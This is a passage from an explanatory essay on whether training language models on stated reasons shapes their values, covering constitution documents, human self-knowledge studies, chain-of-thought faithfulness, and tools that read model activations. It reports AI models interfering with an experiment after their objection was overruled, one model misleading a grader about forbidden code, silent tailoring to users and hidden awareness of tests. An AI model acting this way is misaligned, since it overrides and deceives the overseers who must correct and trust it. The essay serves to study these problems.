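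Four further tests checked whether the model would endorse a therapy client's delusions, break constraints to meet a target, protect itself when acting as an email agent, or abandon a trait when a questioner kept challenging it. Training on the conversations improved behaviour on all four, and training on the documents improved it on most. This supports the finding that conversations about dilemmas help in quite different situations, but it does not show that the reasons were responsible, because no model was trained on the same advice without the reasons.

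Getting the documents to work took many weeks, and early versions badly damaged the model's abilities. The researchers suspect that a document works better when it explains how to balance traits against each other and when to set one aside, but they did not test this separately.

Their difficulties also show how a low misconduct score can mislead. Some versions of the model became worse at using tools because the conversations contained no tool calls. A model that cannot send an email cannot use one for blackmail, and a test could record this as good behaviour. In another case, the researchers tried to teach the model to ask for clarification of unclear requests, but it began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?" because the training examples, though individually sensible, together taught the wrong rule.

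### What the written reasons add

If written reasons do improve a model, they may do so without giving it the developer's values. Language models often fail to draw simple conclusions from facts they learn in fine-tuning. For example, after training on a sentence that names someone's mother, a model may be unable to name the mother's child. The same model can usually draw the conclusion when the sentence is in its prompt. In 2025 experiments with invented facts, models generalized better when the fine-tuning data also included reasoning that a model had written with the facts in its prompt.

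Something similar could happen with rules. Suppose a spec forbids deceiving the people in charge. A response that explains why hiding a changed file would deceive them adds a specific consequence of the rule to the training data, so the model no longer has to derive it. That would be useful, but it would not mean the model had learned why deception is wrong. A developer could test this by comparing training on explanations with training on an equally long list of conclusions without reasons. The version of the spec with subrules is fairly close to such a list, and it accounted for part of the improvement.

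A model also wrote nearly all of these reasons. Claude expanded the constitution into thousands of documents and answers, and a Claude model checked the documents too, so the training text contains Claude's interpretation of what Anthropic meant. If that interpretation has a consistent error, more text will repeat it, much as more verdicts from a rater who never checks plausible titles will repeat her error. In OpenAI's training on beneficial traits, a model likewise wrote the conversations and a model applied the criteria to them.

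### Situations the documents did not cover

Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never took the harmful option in the original tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new situations in which models would still misbehave. In one, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment because it would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The project lead has heard the objection and decided to go ahead.

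Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The Opus models told the team what they had done every time, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of its 20 runs. The researchers had searched for a scenario that caused trouble, partly by testing versions on Opus 4.5, so these rates do not predict how often such interference happens in ordinary use.

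Training on reasons might even contribute to this kind of failure, since a model that weighs reasons can decide that its own objection outweighs an instruction. But models from OpenAI and DeepSeek intervened about as often, and nobody has used this scenario to compare versions of the same model trained with and without explanations.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) objects more generally that documents explaining a norm, like demonstrations of it, don't cover conduct that nobody notices, so a model can fit them equally well by following the norm only when someone might be watching. Documents can cover such conduct, though. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is observing it, and a story can show an AI doing so when it is alone. But a model that had learned to behave well only under observation could also produce the constitution's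 sentence.

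## Whether the stated reasons are the ones at work

Every method that trains on stated reasons assumes those reasons produced the verdict. But an overseer can be wrong about why she preferred an answer, and a model can write an explanation that played no part in its decision. Even a system that has learned her reasons correctly might use them only to win her approval.

### How well people know their own reasons

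*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

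In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who acted either warm or cold. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students said the three traits had made them like him less, which reversed cause and effect. An overseer could make the same mistake if she disliked an answer's conclusion, judged its sources harshly as a result, and then gave the sources as her reason.

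Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their judgments by working out what would plausibly have caused them, not by observing what did, and that they are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. In one test, students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. But 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who read the scene without it predicted much the same effect. Those who had read the description seemed to know no more about its effect than those who were guessing.

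Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain choices they had not made. Each of 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the more attractive face. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned in a later interview.

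Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some explanations fit only the wrong photograph, as when someone who had picked a blonde praised the woman's dark hair. Others fit only the original choice, as when someone praised the woman's smile although the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. People also miss at least half of the switches between tastes as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

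Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary choices and found much better self-knowledge. People made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices, much as a developer fits a reward model.

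The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and earned money for accuracy described that person's weights less accurately than the person did. So people were probably not just inferring their weights from their own behaviour.

Both sets of results make sense if people know how they weigh the attributes they are considering but don't notice influences they wouldn't count as attributes. A rater might report accurately that sources matter more to her than readability, yet not notice that she favours whichever answer appears on the right. Her task is also harder than that of the people choosing homes, who had the attributes in front of them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking study, argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of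 deciding. On this view, a shopper who is unaware of the position effect may still know how she went about choosing. But a developer has to care about the causes too, because a model can learn them from a rater's verdicts.

### When a stated criterion is the better target

Suppose a rater favours answers displayed on the right but always says she chose them for their sources. Her explanations leave out one cause of her verdicts, but they may still be a better guide than the verdicts to what she wants from a model, because she would be unlikely to defend position as a reason once she learned of its effect. A developer who wants a model to meet the standards she endorses on reflection should therefore train it on what she says about sources.

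On this view, a criterion can be worth learning even if it doesn't help predict anyone's choices. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiment with films, for example, people preferred the profiles they had edited, although the edits did not improve predictions. The edits may have described the taste those people endorsed.

This reply works better for criteria than for facts. The stockings were identical, so any difference in quality that a shopper described did not exist. "Good stockings are well made" may be a sound criterion, but a model trained on a shopper's verdict and reason would also learn the false claim that the pair on the right was better made.

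A person who makes up a reason for a swapped photograph hasn't reflected on anything either. To find out which criteria an overseer endorses, a developer could ask her to state them in advance, show her cases where they conflict with her verdicts, and let her decide which to change. This would take much longer than typing a line beside a mark, but it would also let her add criteria she had forgotten. That matters for methods such as the strict version of ReCouPLe, which would suppress both her preference for the right-hand side and any real standard she forgot to mention.

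### Explanations written after the decision

A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the text before it. If a model acting as a judge gives its verdict first, the explanation that follows cannot have affected the verdict. Putting the explanation first does not guarantee that it affects the verdict, because the network may have computed the verdict before it wrote anything. As Barnes pointed out, rewarding accurate answers and plausible explanations does not make the two match.

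In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's verdicts depended on its explanations. They trained the model to reason about two generated images and then choose the one people had preferred. Its accuracy was 72% when it wrote its own reasoning and 73% when they replaced that reasoning with the sentence "I have finished thinking", so it evidently did not need its explanations to choose as accurately.

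They trained a second version with an extra reward. A separate model read the judge's reasoning without the verdict, and the judge received a larger reward if that model could identify which image people had preferred. The second version was 76% accurate with its reasoning and 70% without it, so its verdicts did depend on what it wrote. This judge was also rewarded for correct verdicts, unlike the Qwen team's judge that was rewarded for its reasons alone.

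Asking for reasons first can also change the decision. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports an experiment in which three language models answered questions about affordable housing. When the models explained their answers afterwards, 79% to 99% of the answers matched the ones they gave without explaining, depending on the model. When they explained first, only 65% to 79% matched. A model that gives its reasons first may therefore be explaining a different decision from the one a developer wanted to understand.

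To measure what explanations leave out, researchers often add a hint to a question, find the cases where it changes a model's answer, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight reasoning models and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. The exact figures also depend on how the reasoning is classified, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

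Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, used hints about what a user would like to hear. In one scenario, a model gives its view on resettling Afghan refugees, and the user's politics are apparent from a profile or from recent emails. The researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Their main measure is

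silent tailoring = F × (1 − V),

where F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. If F is 0.5 and V is 0.4, then 30% of all answers follow the preference silently.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce the gap. An assistant that learns its overseer's tastes from her files may therefore give little sign that it is catering to them.

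Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. A short text has to leave out most of what happens in a network. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention a hint passed a different test, which checked whether the model's answer depended on its written reasoning.

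They also drew many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 0.9 for one model. If every explanation had the same chance of mentioning the hint, a chance of about 0.13 would be enough to produce that result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89. Someone who read a single explanation would then usually see no mention of the hint. Drawing more explanations hardly helped for hints hidden in metadata or in visual marks. An incomplete explanation can do as much harm as a false one when a method treats unmentioned features as irrelevant.

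### Editing an answer to test a reason

A developer can test a proposed reason by changing the answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, automate this for reward models. They start with two answers that a reward model has scored:

1. An explainer model proposes specific things that the higher-scoring answer does more of, such as answering the question before giving context.
2. A language model adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, changing as little else as possible. The reward model's score should rise.
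3. The language model removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer. The score should fall.

A reason passes if both scores move as expected. The researchers then train the explainer to favour reasons that passed over reasons that failed. On new pairs scored by three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' reasons passed, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's.

In one of their examples, a user asks for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. One answer works through several steps and gets 24, while the other just gives 4. Both are wrong, but the reward model scored the first 2.4 points higher. When the language model removed the steps, the score fell by 3.6 points, more than the gap between the two answers, so the reward model was apparently rewarding the appearance of careful work.

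A pass can mislead. In another example, the question is "Why can cattle fly?" and the weaker answer is confused and seems to give cattle wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. This counted as evidence that the reward model scores direct answers higher, but the edit also added a clear and correct statement, which alone could explain the increase. The test also checks only the direction of each change, so a reason can pass even if it explains little of the original gap in scores.

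He, Wu and colleagues also used the explanations to correct reward models. They found six superficial features that one reward model seemed to favour, such as padding and polished wording. They added these to answers people had rejected, then trained the reward model to keep scoring those answers lower. Its score on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement came from extra training rather than from the explanations.

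The same test would work on an overseer. If a rater says she rejected one of two answers because its source was invented, a developer could substitute a real source and show her the pair again some weeks later. If her verdict changes with the source but the reward model's score changes only with length, the reward model has learned something other than her reason.

### Translating internal activity into text

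Editing shows what moves a score, but not what a model was considering when it wrote an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, try to read this from the network itself. At each word, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers. One copy of the model learns to describe such a list in a few sentences. A second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. The two train together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, which they measure by

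1 − (average reconstruction error / variance of the internal states).

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average state, and 1 is perfect. The versions for Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nobody supplies correct descriptions. Both copies are first trained on summaries of text, which helps keep the descriptions readable.

The descriptions sometimes contain reasoning that a model never wrote down. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Its written output didn't explain why, but the descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader.

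In a simpler experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system's instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the descriptions of its internal state. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into numerical form, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is evidence that the description captured something that affected the answer, although the model's behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

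They also tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. AI agents investigating the model found the cause of its behaviour more reliably when they could read the descriptions, even without access to its training data. But the copy that wrote the descriptions started from the same model, so it may have drawn partly on what it had already learned about the biases in training instead of reading them from the internal states.

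The descriptions can also be made up. When the researchers checked statements about the text the model was reading, a substantial share were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about general themes were more reliable, as were statements that recurred at neighbouring words. The researchers can't check statements about the model's beliefs against the text, so confirming those takes other evidence, such as the experiment with the odd numbers. The method also writes about 500 tokens for each internal state, so covering every word of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

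### Acting on the reasons or on the verdict

Even if all these checks succeed and a developer confirms that a system has learned the overseer's real reasons, the system might not apply them. A system that predicted her verdicts perfectly in every possible case would need the same knowledge. To predict the rice rater's verdicts, for example, it would have to represent both that she rejects invented sources and that she never looks up plausible titles. It would therefore contain her criteria as well as her mistakes, though perhaps not in a form that anyone could separate.

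Lang and Forré give one formula for G, the value of an answer by the rater's criteria, and another for G_O, the value she will believe it has. A system that knows her weights, her beliefs and the facts can calculate both. When she doesn't look up the invented article, a system that acts on G picks answer A, and one that acts on G_O picks answer B. The two systems can have the same knowledge of her and differ only in which quantity they act on.

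A system that acts on G_O can explain the overseer's reasons perfectly, just as a model can recite a constitution without following it. Rewarding the system for stating those reasons would not make it act on them, because stating them would be another way to win approval. The model that exploited the supposed biases of reward models was an artificial example of such a system, since it used its knowledge of an evaluator to raise its score.

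The two systems behave identically whenever her beliefs about the answers are correct, so no number of such cases can show a developer which system they have. Any uncorrected mistakes in the training data favour the system that acts on G_O, just as they favour the human simulator in the diamond example.

### A case that could tell them apart

A test needs cases in which the developer can show that the overseer errs by her own criteria. Suppose the developer collects pairs of answers in which the better-written one cites an invented article with a plausible title, and the overseer prefers it. The developer then shows her that the article does not exist, and she changes her verdict. Her reversal shows that her first verdict violated her own standard and not just the developer's.

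The developer can then give the system similar pairs and ask it to choose an answer for her. The choice is informative only if the system knows that the article is invented and that she won't look it up:

| What the system knows | If it seeks her approval | If it applies her criteria |
|---|---|---|
| The article is invented, and she will not look | B | A |
| The article is invented, and she will look | A | A |
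| Nothing suggests that the article is invented | B | B |

In the last row, a system that chooses B does so out of ignorance rather than a wish to please. So the developer should first ask the system, in separate conversations, whether the article exists and which answer the rater would prefer. If a system that applies the rater's criteria picks A in 90% of the first-row cases, and one that seeks her approval picks A in 10%, then each choice of A in those cases makes the odds that the system is applying her criteria, rather than seeking her approval, 9 times higher.

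The developer can also compare the first two rows, where the answers are the same and only the information about whether the rater looks up sources changes. A system that applies her criteria should make the same choice in both. If it picks B 5% of the time when she will look them up and 65% of the time when she won't, the 60-point difference measures how much its choice depends on her not checking.

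A system that seeks approval could still pass if it suspected a test, because it would expect the developer to look up the source later and approve of A. It might not voice that suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their method to Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. In 10 of them, the descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 it never said so. The developer would therefore need cases that look like ordinary work, with mistakes that the system has no reason to think anyone will discover.
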